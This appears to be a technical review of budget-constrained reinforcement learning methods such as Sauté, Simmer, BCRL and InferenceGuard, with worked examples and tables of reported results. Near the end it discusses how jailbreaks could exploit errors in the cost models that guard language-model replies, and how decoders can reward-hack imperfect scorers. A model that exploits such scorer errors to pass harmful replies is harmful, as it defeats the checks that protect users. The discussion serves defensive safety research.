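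McMahan and Zhu tested their algorithms on random knapsack tasks with rewards and costs between 0 and 1. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, and the approximate method, which allowed a 10% overspend, took 2 seconds for 100 steps. The budgets were 15 and 100, which no run could have exceeded, so these tests measured only speed. A separate test used budgets of 0.1 and 10 and runs of 10 to 50 steps. On these tasks, the policy that had to stay within the budget earned nearly as much reward as the one that could overspend slightly, even in the worst of ten trials.

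McMahan's *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives an approximation scheme for a single expected-cost, almost-sure or anytime constraint. The scheme satisfies the constraint but gives up a small, adjustable amount of reward.

### Several constraints and several agents

The algorithm in McMahan's 2025 paper on approximability handles a fixed number of constraints at once, including different kinds. It earns at least the best achievable reward and exceeds each limit by at most $\epsilon$. According to the paper, it is the first polynomial-time algorithm with any guarantee for chance constraints.

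In this algorithm, the agent carries a budget and, with each action, chooses a new budget for every possible next state. Under an expected-cost constraint, the cost of the step plus the probability-weighted average of these new budgets must not exceed the current budget. An almost-sure constraint uses the largest of the new budgets instead of the average.

The rough-ground task has a budget of 3. Under the expected-cost constraint, the robot can allot 4 to runs that begin on rough ground and 2 to runs that begin on smooth ground, since the average is 3. These amounts are enough for the shortcut in each case. Under the almost-sure constraint, neither amount may exceed 3, so the robot can take the shortcut only on runs that begin on smooth ground. The agent has no reason to allot less than it is allowed, so in the almost-sure case the allotted budget is the remaining budget.

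Choosing a budget for every possible next state is itself a knapsack problem. McMahan solves it approximately by going through the next states one at a time and rounding the running total. The bound on the running time is polynomial, but for one constraint it grows with $H^7S^6$, which is $10^{26}$ for 100 steps and 100 states, so the result matters more for theory than for practice. The exponents rise with the number of constraints, and McMahan proves that some such growth is unavoidable.

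*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) extends anytime constraints to several agents, each with its own budget. Whether an action is safe for one agent can then depend on the others. For example, two robots may each be able to enter a narrow passage alone but not together. Finding any joint policy that keeps every agent within budget is NP-hard, even for two agents with one state and two joint actions.

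The algorithm first lists every situation the agents could reach through joint actions that are safe for one step. It then works backwards, discarding any joint action that could lead to a dead end and any situation with no joint action left. In the robot example with a budget of 1, this would remove the ledge. With a single agent, dead ends can stay in place with a value of $-\infty$, but a game may have several equilibria, and one of them could have that value even though a safe one exists. After pruning, the algorithm solves a linear program for each remaining situation. This gives an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by a change that keeps everyone within budget. Rounding the costs makes the running time polynomial here too, for a fixed number of agents.

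### Forbidding an overspend instead of penalising it

Sauté needs very little knowledge in advance. The agent finds out the cost of a step after taking it, so the method works in an environment that nobody has modelled. However, the agent overspends while it learns, and the designer has to choose a penalty size. Forbidding risky actions can prevent overspending even during training, but it requires knowing before each action how much that action could cost, and the agent must always have a permitted action available. McMahan and Zhu leave open how an agent that starts without this knowledge could learn a safe policy without ever overspending during training.

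*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks where the agent decides when to intervene, such as when to give a diabetic patient fast-acting or long-acting insulin. Interventions use up a budget, and the agent observes how much is left. The paper's system, MINT, forbids any intervention that would use more than the remaining budget. It assumes that the current state and action determine how much budget an intervention uses, and that doing nothing uses none. Doing nothing therefore has a minimal budget of zero in every state, so checking one step ahead is enough to keep every run within budget.

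The budget check works for a resource that the agent itself spends, but it cannot prevent dangerously low blood sugar, which depends on how the patient's body responds. For such risks, Mguni and colleagues add an optional shield that simulates a few steps ahead and rejects actions that lead to a prohibited state. In simulated diabetes, MINT kept glucose within the target range 90.9% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a policy that received the same state but made all its choices in one step. This result supports deciding whether to intervene separately from how, as MINT does, but it does not compare forbidding actions with penalising them.

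*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) filters the actions of a trained policy without changing its training. With a remaining budget of $z_t$ and $T-t$ steps left, the filter allows a cost of at most about $z_t/(T-t)$ on the next step, and less in dense or changing traffic. If the proposed action would exceed this limit, the filter substitutes a fallback action. The method therefore requires the length of the run, an estimate of each action's cost before the agent takes it, and a fallback within the limit in every state.

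This rule is much stricter than MINT's. With a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, it allows a cost of 0.025 on the first step. Even if the agent uses none of its budget, the filter blocks any action with a cost of 1 until about the last 25 steps. In the rough-ground task, it allows a cost of 1.5 on the first of the two steps, so it rejects crossing rough ground at a cost of 2, although the budget of 3 would cover it.

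Tomashevskiy proves that a run stays within budget if the allowances add up to no more than the budget. The sum can exceed the budget when the agent incurs less cost than it is allowed. Over 1,000 steps without any cost, for example, the basic allowances add up to about 7.5 times the budget. The run still stays within budget, because a cost of at most $z_t/(T-t)$ can never exceed the remaining budget $z_t$.

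In four simulated driving tasks, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The baseline was the same policy without a filter, so the comparison does not show whether an allowance based on the remaining budget works better than a fixed one. The budget limits driving too close to other vehicles, a proxy for collisions, so collisions could still happen even if every run stayed within budget.

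## Training one policy for many budgets

Sootla and colleagues apply Sauté through a wrapper that replaces the environment's `reset` function, which begins an episode, and its `step` function, which carries out one action.

```
reset():
    s = environment.reset()
    d = safety budget for this episode
    z = d / D
    return (s, z)

step(a):
    s, r, c = environment.step(a)
    z = (z - c / D) / gamma_c
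    if z < 0:
        r = -n
    return (s, z), r
```

The constant $D$ sets the scale of $z$. Sootla and colleagues set $D$ to the budget, so $z$ starts at 1. The learner receives one extra input and a single reward. It has no multiplier to adjust and no separate estimate of future cost to learn, and the only new setting is the penalty $n$. In the basic version of their code, the reward after a breach is the lowest possible in the task, which they take to be zero. They lower it for some tasks, such as the double pendulum, where it is $-200$.

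They trained three standard algorithms on a wrapped pendulum task: TRPO, SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO. They also trained two model-based algorithms, which learn to predict the environment and then train or plan using those predictions. In each case the wrapper handled the safety constraint, and the algorithm needed only superficial changes.

### Changing the budget after training

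In the pseudocode, the budget $d$ appears only in `reset`. As long as $D$ is fixed, `step` works the same way for every budget, so the best action with 8 units left does not depend on whether the run started with 10 units or 80. A budget-conditioned policy, which chooses actions from both the ordinary state and $z$, can therefore work for many budgets. To change the budget after training, the designer changes the starting value of $z$. A Lagrangian learner's budget can't be changed this way, because $d$ enters through the multiplier during training and the finished policy has no input for it.

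In the rough-ground task, the best rule at the junction is to take the shortcut whenever at least 2 units remain. This rule doesn't depend on the starting budget, which may have been 3 when the agent learned it. With a starting budget of 4, an agent following the same rule takes the shortcut on every run, because 2 units are left even after rough ground.

However, a trained network may not have learned this rule. With a budget of 3, the agent reaches the junction with either 1 or 3 units left, and it learns to take the detour with 1 and the shortcut with 3. Any switching point between 1 and 3 fits that experience equally well. Suppose the network switches at 1.2. If the designer then raises the budget to 3.5, the agent has 1.5 units left after rough ground, takes the shortcut and overspends by 0.5.

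Sootla and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training separate sets of policies for budgets of 40, 60 and 80, with five random seeds, and then running the policies trained at 60 with budgets of 40 and 80. These performed about as well as the policies trained for those budgets, but some runs were outliers. They also trained policies on a budget drawn afresh from the range 5 to 100, and these kept to the budgets of 40 and 80 better than the policies trained at 60 did.

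The outliers occur because an agent trained with a budget of 60 has 40 remaining only after spending 20 units, usually well into a run, and never has 80 remaining. Drawing the budget at random gives the agent experience of starting with either amount. However, 40 and 80 lie well inside the range from 5 to 100, so the test shows that the policy can interpolate between budgets but gives little evidence about budgets outside that range.

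With random budgets, the wrapper should also divide by a fixed scale, such as the largest budget in the range. If it divided by each episode's own budget, every episode would start at $z = 1$, and the agent could not tell a budget of 5 from one of 100 until it had incurred some cost. The pair $(s, z)$ would no longer be Markovian either, since the same collision would reduce $z$ by different amounts in different episodes.

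### Simmer: starting strict

Sauté aims for a safe policy at the end of training but does not limit constraint violations before then. To reduce these violations, the follow-up method, Simmer, starts training under a strict budget and raises it towards the target.

Training starts with a low budget because Sootla and colleagues observed that safety costs usually surge early in training, and that the surge is smaller when the budget is lower. They hypothesized that an agent quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe, so a low budget limits the damage while it learns.

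This order also suits Sauté's reward because, if the scale stays fixed, raising the budget changes where runs start but not the reward for any pair $(s, z)$. What the agent learned with 10 units or fewer therefore remains correct when the budget rises to 25.

Sootla and colleagues assume that the agent can solve the task under every budget in the schedule, so every budget, including the first, must be at least the minimal budget of the starting state. Starting with a strict budget can also teach the agent habits that it later has to give up. For example, the robot at the dock must take the road when its budget is 1. It can take the ledge, which causes far less damage on average, only when its budget reaches 2.

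They treat choosing the schedule as a separate decision problem. After every epoch (one round of collecting runs and updating the policy), a scheduler may move the budget up or down by a limited amount to minimise violations of the target budget over all of training. Solving this exactly looks infeasible, because the scheduler has only one training run to learn from and cannot observe the learner's full state. They instead offer two heuristics, both of which raise the budget when costs are well below it and lower it when costs are well above it.

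### The PI controller

One scheduler borrows the proportional and integral terms that Stooke and colleagues used to adjust a Lagrangian multiplier, and applies them to the budget. The designer supplies a planned sequence of budgets $d^{\text{ref}}_k$, one for each epoch $k$. The controller measures how far the observed cost $\hat C_k$ fell short of the plan and adjusts the actual budget $d_k$:

$$e_k = d^{\text{ref}}_k - \hat C_k, \qquad d_{k+1} = d_k + \mathrm{clip}\Big(K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{i \le k} e_i\Big).$$

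The sum covers a window of recent epochs, and the clip limits how far the budget can move at once. $\hat C_k$ is the largest cost of any run in the epoch for an almost-sure constraint, and the average cost for an expected-cost constraint.

The integral term can keep the budget rising even after an epoch that costs more than planned. On the pendulum, Sootla and colleagues set $K_P = 0.01$ and $K_I = 0.005$. If an epoch costs 5 more than planned and there are no earlier errors, the proportional term lowers the budget by 0.05 and the integral term lowers it by 0.025. If each of the ten epochs before it cost 2 less than planned, the errors add up to $20 - 5 = 15$, so the integral term instead adds 0.075 and the budget rises by 0.025 overall.

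The full version also corrects for clipping and can smooth the errors over time. If the clip holds the budget back for many epochs, the sum of errors would otherwise keep growing and take a long time to shrink, so the controller feeds the clipped-off amount back into the next adjustment. In their tests, heavy smoothing kept the budget close to the plan but allowed violations to continue, which they attribute to the smoothing filtering out isolated breaches. With almost no smoothing, the controller reacted to most breaches but changed the budget aggressively early in training. They recommend little smoothing and small gains.

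### The Q-learning scheduler

The alternative scheduler is a small reinforcement learner. Its states are the budgets on a fixed list, and its actions are to move down one place, stay, or move up one place. Its reward depends on how the epoch's cost compares with the current budget, up to a threshold (1 on the pendulum).

| Cost in this epoch | Lower the budget | Keep it | Raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
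| Well above the budget | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Near the budget | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Well below the budget | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The scheduler learns a value for each budget and action. It acts at random 5% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. The rewards already contain the designer's rule of thumb, so the scheduler only has to learn when to switch from one budget to the next. The PI controller takes these switching times from the plan.

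Its rewards also change over time, since a budget that led to breaches in epoch 10 may be easy to stay within by epoch 200. Sootla and colleagues found that learning quickly helped, and suggest this is partly because a fast learner also forgets quickly.

They compared both schedulers with Sauté PPO at a fixed budget on the pendulum, under an almost-sure constraint. Apart from an early burst of violations, both schedulers had fairly few runs over budget, and fewer than the fixed budget had. The PI controller did better than the Q-learning scheduler, but it also had more prior information. The pendulum has three state variables and one action, and they tested neither scheduler on a more complex task.

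They also contrast Simmer with an earlier curriculum method, in which a pre-trained teacher resets the learner when it enters a dangerous state. A teacher is useful when it can transfer between tasks. Simmer needs no pre-training, so it suits a new task the designer knows little about.

### Adding the remaining budget to Lagrangian learners

A designer can also add $z$ to the observations of a Lagrangian learner without reshaping the reward. Sootla and colleagues did this for Lagrangian PPO on the pendulum, with a constraint on the average cost. With the same default settings, the ordinary learner had trouble converging, while the learner with $z$ almost never exceeded the limit and needed neither scheduler. They acknowledge that tuning would improve the ordinary learner, so the gain over a well-tuned one may be smaller.

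On the static point goal task, a simulated robot must drive around a large hazard to reach its goal, much as in the crossing paths example. Adding $z$ to the stronger PID Lagrangian method on this task made training more stable and the resulting policies safer across three training runs.

This gain probably comes from easier learning, because the best policy for an expected-cost constraint needs only the current state, and $z$ should therefore add little to what a perfect learner could achieve. Sootla and colleagues point out that costs in these tasks are sparse and that an ordinary learner finds out about a violation only after the episode, whereas a learner with $z$ can see throughout the episode how close the agent is to the limit.

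Adding $z$ does not turn an average constraint into an almost-sure one, as the CarGoal1 experiment by Moghimi and Ávila Pires showed.

### Simmer on Safety Gym

For the larger tasks in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, Sootla and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, one step every 200 epochs, instead of using either scheduler. They also added $z$ to the PID Lagrangian method. The table compares this with the plain PID Lagrangian method trained with a budget of 25. The returns and final costs are averages over the last 15 epochs.

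| Task | Return (PID / Simmer) | Final cost (PID / Simmer) | Cost per 100 training steps (PID / Simmer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.2 / 25.2 | 25.6 / 24.6 | 2.51 / 1.77 |
| PointButton1 | 10.5 / 10.4 | 24.0 / 24.4 | 2.56 / 1.83 |
| PointPush1 | 10.5 / 10.3 | 23.6 / 25.9 | 2.28 / 1.77 |
| CarGoal1 | 27.5 / 24.0 | 22.7 / 25.3 | 2.55 / 1.78 |
| CarButton1 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 25.0 / 26.0 | 2.55 / 1.81 |
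| CarPush1 | 6.7 / 8.0 | 19.4 / 17.6 | 2.01 / 1.44 |

Simmer reduced the cost incurred during training by 22% to 30%, almost entirely because of its budget schedule. If the four budgets last equally long, they average 17.5 per episode of 1,000 steps, or 1.75 per 100 steps. Simmer's training cost was between 1.77 and 1.83 per 100 steps on five of the six tasks. Any learner that kept its average cost close to the scheduled budget would have shown about the same reduction.

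Simmer's final policies were no safer than the PID method's. Sootla and colleagues write that Simmer generally outperforms the PID method on safety costs, but its average final cost was higher on four of the six tasks and slightly above 25 on three. Most of the differences between the methods are smaller than the variation within each. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the schedule and the extra input, because Simmer had both, and on some tasks it also used a different proportional gain.

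They give no guarantee of safety, and they acknowledge that an agent that has to discover by trial what is unsafe will inevitably commit a burst of violations at first. Lowering the first budget shrinks this burst but doesn't remove it, and they see no way to remove it without further assumptions about the environment. Simmer also uses more data, since the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies on the way to the one the designer wants. On PointPush1, some training runs reached a return of about 15 and others only about 5, which they attribute to the agent settling into local optima.

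In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues note that adding $z$ enlarges the state, which usually requires more samples, and that a Lagrangian method can be more efficient. They suggest exploiting the known rule for updating $z$. An agent that records a step from $s$ to $s'$ at a cost of 1 can compute how that step would have changed any value of $z$, so it could reuse the record as if it had 5 units left, or 50. They leave this for future work, but it is the basis of a method for learning from recorded data.

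### Learning from recorded data

Sometimes an agent cannot be allowed to explore. Ships in the Singapore Strait, for example, cannot practise near-collisions, but their transponders have logged years of traffic. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such records without new interaction. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) use it in *Beyond Hard Constraints* to train budget-conditioned policies, with a method they call budget-conditioned reachability (BCRL).

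BCRL first ignores the reward and estimates two functions from the records. $Q_c(s,a)$ is the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V_c(s)$ is the lowest of these values over all actions. An action is safe for a budget $b$ if $Q_c(s,a) \le b$, so the set of safe actions grows with the budget.

This resembles the minimal budget, but it uses the average outcome instead of the worst one. For the robot at the dock, the ledge uses 2 units in the worst case and the road uses 1. On average, ignoring discounting, the ledge uses 0.02 and the road still uses 1. With a budget of 0.5, BCRL would allow the ledge and rule out the road, but no policy would be safe under an almost-sure constraint.

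The safe sets depend on the budget, so the agent has to track it. In a deterministic task, BCRL uses Sauté's update, $b' = (b - c)/\gamma$. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a deterministic policy then meets the constraint exactly when it takes only safe actions. In a random task this update can fail, because after bad luck the remaining budget may be too small for any action to count as safe. They replace it with what they call soft budget tracking:

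$$b' = V_c(s') + \frac{b - Q_c(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The difference $b - Q_c(s,a)$ is the slack, the part of the budget that the agent does not need on average. The new budget is the amount the next state requires plus the slack. This new budget always allows at least one safe action.

Suppose the robot starts at the dock with a budget of 0.5 and takes the ledge, so the slack is 0.48. If it reaches the goal, it has 0.48 left. If it falls onto the ramp, where it takes 1 more unit of damage on average, its budget rises to 1.48, even though the fall did 1 unit of damage. A run that includes a fall ends with 2 units of damage on average, four times the starting budget.

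This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the expected cost. Suppose that the expected future cost after the next step is at most $b'$. The expected cost from the current step is then at most

$$c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b'] = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_c(s')] + b - Q_c(s,a) = b,$$

because $Q_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_c(s')]$. Repeating the argument over longer and longer horizons shows that any policy that takes only safe actions has an expected cost of at most its starting budget. The converse fails in random tasks, since some policies that meet the constraint take actions outside the safe sets, so BCRL can be too cautious.

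To train the policy, BCRL takes a recorded step, draws a budget at random between $Q_c(s,a)$ and the largest possible budget, and computes the next budget from the formula. Every record has some budget for which its action was safe, so the method discards no data, and one record can train the policy for many budgets. Training uses implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that estimates values only for actions in the records and then imitates the more rewarding ones. BCRL uses no multiplier or penalty, and nothing blocks an unsafe action when the policy runs. Brahmanage and Kumar rely on the policy staying close to its training data, which contains only safe pairings of action and budget.

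### Comparison with sequence models

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) handles many budgets by treating control as sequence prediction. Given a target return, a target cost and the recent states and actions, it predicts what the recorded agents did next in runs that ended with those totals. After each step the user subtracts the cost just incurred from the target cost, which therefore equals the remaining budget.

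CDT and BCRL learn to use this number differently. CDT learns which actions accompanied a given cost in the records, though that cost may have been due to luck. On the ramp, the robot had crept in every run that finished without further damage, so a CDT model given a target of zero would also creep, and would slip half the time. A slip would lower its target to $-1$, which appears in no recorded run. BCRL estimates that creeping has an average cost of 1, so it does not treat creeping as safe for a budget of zero.

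Brahmanage and Kumar compared the two methods on 38 simulated tasks, with three budgets and three random seeds for each. They included CAPS, which trains several policies and switches between them according to the remaining budget. The table gives the average reward, normalised for each task, and then the average cost as a multiple of the budget.

| Method | Tasks with average cost within budget | SafetyGym (21 tasks) | BulletGym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive driving (9 tasks) |
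|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 21 of 38 | 0.54, cost 1.06 | 0.68, cost 1.04 | 0.42, cost 0.80 |
| CAPS | 34 of 38 | 0.36, cost 0.76 | 0.57, cost 0.86 | 0.38, cost 0.54 |
| BCRL | 38 of 38 | 0.38, cost 0.57 | 0.58, cost 0.67 | 0.69, cost 0.81 |

CDT earned more reward than BCRL on the robot tasks, but it exceeded the budget on many of them. In driving, BCRL earned far more than CDT at about the same safety cost. On the robot tasks, BCRL earned only slightly more than CAPS. The reported training times are a few minutes for BCRL and two to three hours for the baselines, though the comparison is described as approximate.

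"Within budget" here means on average across runs and budgets. On PointButton1, BCRL's cost averaged 0.79 times the budget, with a standard deviation of 2.10. Since costs are never negative, a spread that large means some results were far over budget.

The perfect score also depends on a setting that controls how strongly the cost estimate leans towards the lowest-cost recorded actions. Brahmanage and Kumar varied it on eight tasks. Their main results match a value of 0.3 on the four SafetyGym tasks and 0.2 on the four BulletGym tasks. At 0.2, three of the SafetyGym tasks would have exceeded the budget, and at 0.3 the BulletGym task BallRun would have used about three times its budget. A designer with only recorded data could not run trials to find the right value.

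They found that the safe sets are not very restrictive. When at least 15 units of budget remain, nearly all recorded actions count as safe in most of the tasks. They take this as a sign that the method is not overcautious, but it also means the safe sets constrain the agent mainly when the budget is small or almost spent. In a small grid world where they could compute the best possible policy, BCRL matched that policy when there was no randomness and earned slightly less when there was. It met the limit in both cases.

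The shipping test used about two years of traffic in the Singapore Strait. The agent steered one vessel through the most congested fifth of the scenarios. It earned a reward of 100 for reaching its goal and incurred a cost of 1 whenever it came within 555 metres of another ship.

| | Time spent within 555 m of another ship | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% |
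| CAPS | 23% | 73% |

Two other offline methods spent less time close to other ships, 11% and 17%, but one reached its goal in 23% of runs and the other never did. BCRL's path was also the closest to the captains', averaging 52 metres from the real ship's route. Its reduction in close encounters is modest compared with the variation of 3 percentage points across seeds, and the other ships replayed their recorded paths, so they could not react to the agent as real crews would. The test did not include CDT.

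## Unavoidable risk, unmeasured costs and several budgets

Sauté's safety theorem assumes that some policy never exceeds the safety budget. In some tasks, random noise makes every policy exceed it occasionally, and in others, the measured cost differs from the harm the designer cares about.

### Noise that no policy can avoid

Sootla and colleagues give Gaussian transitions as an example that meets their continuity assumption. The next state then follows a bell curve centred on a value that depends on the current state and action. The curve falls off quickly but never reaches zero, so every action has some chance of leading almost anywhere.

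Suppose a drone has to hover over a landing pad for 1,000 steps. At each step it can steer to any point, and the wind then pushes it sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 25 cm. The edges of the pad are 1 metre from its centre. Each step that ends beyond an edge has a safety cost of 1, and the budget is 3, so four such steps exceed it.

| Policy | Chance that a step ends off the pad | Chance of overspending in a run | Average loss, one-off penalty of 1,000 | Value, infinite penalty |
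|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover at the centre | 0.006% | 6 in 10 million | 0.0006 | $-\infty$ |
| Hover 25 cm off centre | 0.135% | about 5% | about 48 | $-\infty$ |
| Fly away and stay away | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | $-\infty$ |

The theorem therefore does not apply, and careful hovering scores higher than leaving the pad only if the penalty is finite. A cost that rose smoothly at the pad's edge would satisfy the continuity assumption, but the difficulty would remain.

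The minimal budget for this task is 1,000, because each of the 1,000 steps could end off the pad. With that budget the constraint rules out nothing. But if the designer modelled the wind with the same bell curve cut off at 1 metre, a drone at the centre would never leave the pad, and a budget of zero would be enough. The two models differ on about one step in 16,000, so the designer usually couldn't tell them apart from a log of 1,000 steps. Whether an almost-sure constraint is achievable can therefore depend on the far tail of a noise model, where the designer has the least data. A chance constraint is less sensitive to that tail, and the drone at the centre meets one with a tolerance of one in a million under either model.

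Sootla and colleagues avoided the problem in their robot navigation tests. The standard Safety Gym tasks scatter hazards at random, and some layouts may leave the robot no route within budget. The researchers fixed the hazard near the goal and varied only the robot's starting position, because they did not want to "contaminate our experiments with unsolvable problems". This is a reasonable way to test a method that aims at almost-sure safety, but the tests do not show how the method behaves when some episodes have no safe solution, a situation that a robot in an unfamiliar building might well face.

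### Tracking a budget while a language model writes

Text generation does not have this kind of noise. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and adding a chosen token to the text has only one possible outcome. As long as some reply stays within budget, the procedure that picks the tokens, called a decoder, can in principle always produce one.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies Sauté's construction to language models. Its method, InferenceGuard, steers the model's choices during writing without changing the model's weights. Jun Wang and Haitham Bou Ammar co-wrote both this paper and *Sauté RL*. The work appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*.

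The state consists of the prompt, the tokens so far and the remaining budget $z$, which follows Sauté's update. The reward comes only at the end of the reply, from a reward model that scores helpfulness. If $z$ has fallen to zero or below, the decoder receives a penalty of $n$ instead. The safety cost comes from a cost model, a neural network trained on people's comparisons of replies to score harmfulness. It can score an unfinished reply, so the decoder can detect a breach before the reply ends.

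InferenceGuard then searches for a good reply within budget:

1. The language model writes a batch of candidate continuations, 128 in the main tests, each 32 tokens long.
2. The decoder scores each candidate and gives the penalty to those that have used up their budget.
3. If every candidate fails, the decoder samples again and bars the tokens that the failed candidates used at the same positions.
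4. The decoder keeps the best quarter of the candidates and continues from them, up to a length of 128 tokens.

An optional critic network with about 0.7 billion parameters helps with the scoring. It takes the language model's internal state and $z$ and predicts whether the finished reply will stay within budget and how much reward it will earn.

Tracking $z$ helps only if the search looks ahead. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues also considered adding $z$ to two existing methods that choose one token at a time, and found it ineffective. In these methods, $z$ does not affect which token is chosen until the budget runs out, and after that no later token can repair the reply.

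Their safety theorem has the same form and premise as Sauté's. They explain "almost surely" as a probability "approaching one", but it means a probability of exactly one. The penalty at $z = 0$ also violates their semi-continuity assumption. This does no harm, because replies have a maximum length and a finite vocabulary, so the problem is finite and doesn't need the assumption.

The algorithm itself has no such guarantee, because it samples only a tiny share of the possible replies. In the tests, it ran at most two rounds of sampling per block. If the last round also produces no candidate within budget, the algorithm continues with the over-budget candidates it has.

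Ji, Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3, using prompts from a public safety dataset and a budget of 10. One baseline, best-of-$N$, draws $N$ complete replies and keeps the one with the best score. They ran it both with a fixed multiplier on the cost and with Sauté's penalty.

| Method | Alpaca: replies within budget | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: seconds per reply | Beaver: replies within budget | Beaver: reward |
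|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| Best of 200, multiplier | 54.2% | 5.25 | 58 | 85.8% | 6.61 |
| Best of 200, budget penalty | 60.1% | 7.51 | 58 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 |

With the same 200 samples, the budget penalty beat the multiplier on both safety and reward. The multiplier penalises cost even when a reply is well within budget, and Ji, Ramesh and colleagues mostly fixed it at 5 instead of tuning it. InferenceGuard kept far more replies within budget on Alpaca, but about 9 in 100 still exceeded it, and each reply took more than a minute.

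The results also conflict with an assumption of the theory. Sauté requires costs that are never negative, and Ji, Ramesh and colleagues call this assumption natural for language models. Yet they report negative average costs for many methods, including all of those they ran on Beaver. If negative scores enter the running total, a harmless opening that scores $-5$ raises the remaining budget for the rest of the reply from 10 to 15. Setting negative scores to zero would restore the assumption, but it would also change the cost being constrained.

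### When the cost model is wrong

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues used the same cost model to train the critic, guide the search and evaluate the replies, so the 91% and 100% measure how well the search satisfied the cost model, not how often a person would judge the replies harmless.

A decoder that never exceeds its measured budget can still produce harmful replies, because the cost model makes mistakes. Suppose the cost model passes every harmless reply and, by mistake, 2% of harmful ones. On a prompt where 30% of the language model's replies are harmless, about 31% pass, and only 4% or 5% of those are harmful. On a prompt where one reply in 1,000 is harmless, about 2% pass, and 95% of those are harmful. A search over 128 independent candidates finds a passing reply on this second prompt 93% of the time, and that reply is usually harmful. The cost model's errors therefore matter most on prompts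 where harmless replies are rare, which are the prompts for which the designer wanted the constraint.

A wider search does not fix this. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of methods including best-of-$N$, the true reward inevitably rises and then falls as a decoder selects harder on an imperfect reward model's score. It proposes limiting how hard the decoder selects. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that drawing more samples leads to the best reply if the reward and cost models are accurate, but may not if they contain errors.

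People who write jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into harmful replies, would look for such errors. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues have yet to check whether their guarantees hold against jailbreaks, which they leave to future work. In *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, Tan, Dong and colleagues target jailbreaks with a decoder that accumulates risk over the whole reply, and they also try to avoid refusing harmless requests.

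A learned cost model also limits methods that don't track a budget. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) score replies by reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. They choose $\lambda$ by binary search on a small set of calibration prompts, which works because the expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows. Their limit applies to the average cost over all prompts, so low costs on ordinary questions can offset high costs on dangerous ones. They call this a soft constraint and warn that the calibration may suffer if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. A per-reply budget prevents costs from offsetting each other across prompts, but both approaches take the cost model's scores as given.

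Some costs can be measured without a learned classifier. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, combines a safe model with a more useful one and limits how far the combined next-token probabilities may diverge from the safe model's. The decoder can compute this divergence exactly at every step. The paper proves that the whole reply stays within a global budget if the limits for the individual steps add up to no more than that budget. The designer still has to decide whether divergence from the safe model is a good measure of copyright risk.

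Part of the cost of a robot's action may also be unknown until after the robot acts. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the state of a decoder that chooses blocks of robot actions. It separates the part of a block's cost that is known in advance from the random part, and keeps the random part inside the average over possible futures. Suppose 3 units remain and a block costs 1 for certain plus either 0 or 3 with equal probability. A decoder that updated the budget with average costs would accept the block because 0.5 units would remain on average, but half of the runs would end at $-1$.

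### Several budgets at once

Designers often want to limit more than one cost. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) treats text generation as a problem with several learned costs, such as one for toxicity, each with its own threshold. If five cost models each wrongly flag 5% of harmless replies and their mistakes are independent, about 77% of harmless replies pass all five.

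Sootla and colleagues did not address multiple constraints in *Sauté RL*. They note that each constraint adds a variable to the state, which could make the method hard to scale, and that reshaping the objective could also become difficult. The obvious extension is to track a remaining budget for each constraint, $z^1, \dots, z^m$, and apply the penalty once any is negative.

The earlier task with 100 states and a budget of 25 had 2,600 pairs of state and total cost. A second budget of the same size raises this to 67,600 combinations, and a third to about 1.8 million. A neural network needs only one more input per budget, but it still has to learn how the best action changes across the combinations, including those that rarely occur in training. A Lagrangian method adds one multiplier per constraint and leaves the state unchanged.

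An agent may be able to meet each of its budgets separately but not all of them together. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a road that uses 2 units of a noise budget or by a ledge that uses 2 units of a collision budget. If only noise is limited to 1 unit, it can take the ledge, and if only collisions are limited to 1 unit, it can take the road. If both are limited to 1 unit, it has no safe route. McMahan and Zhu proved that even determining whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard with two budgets.

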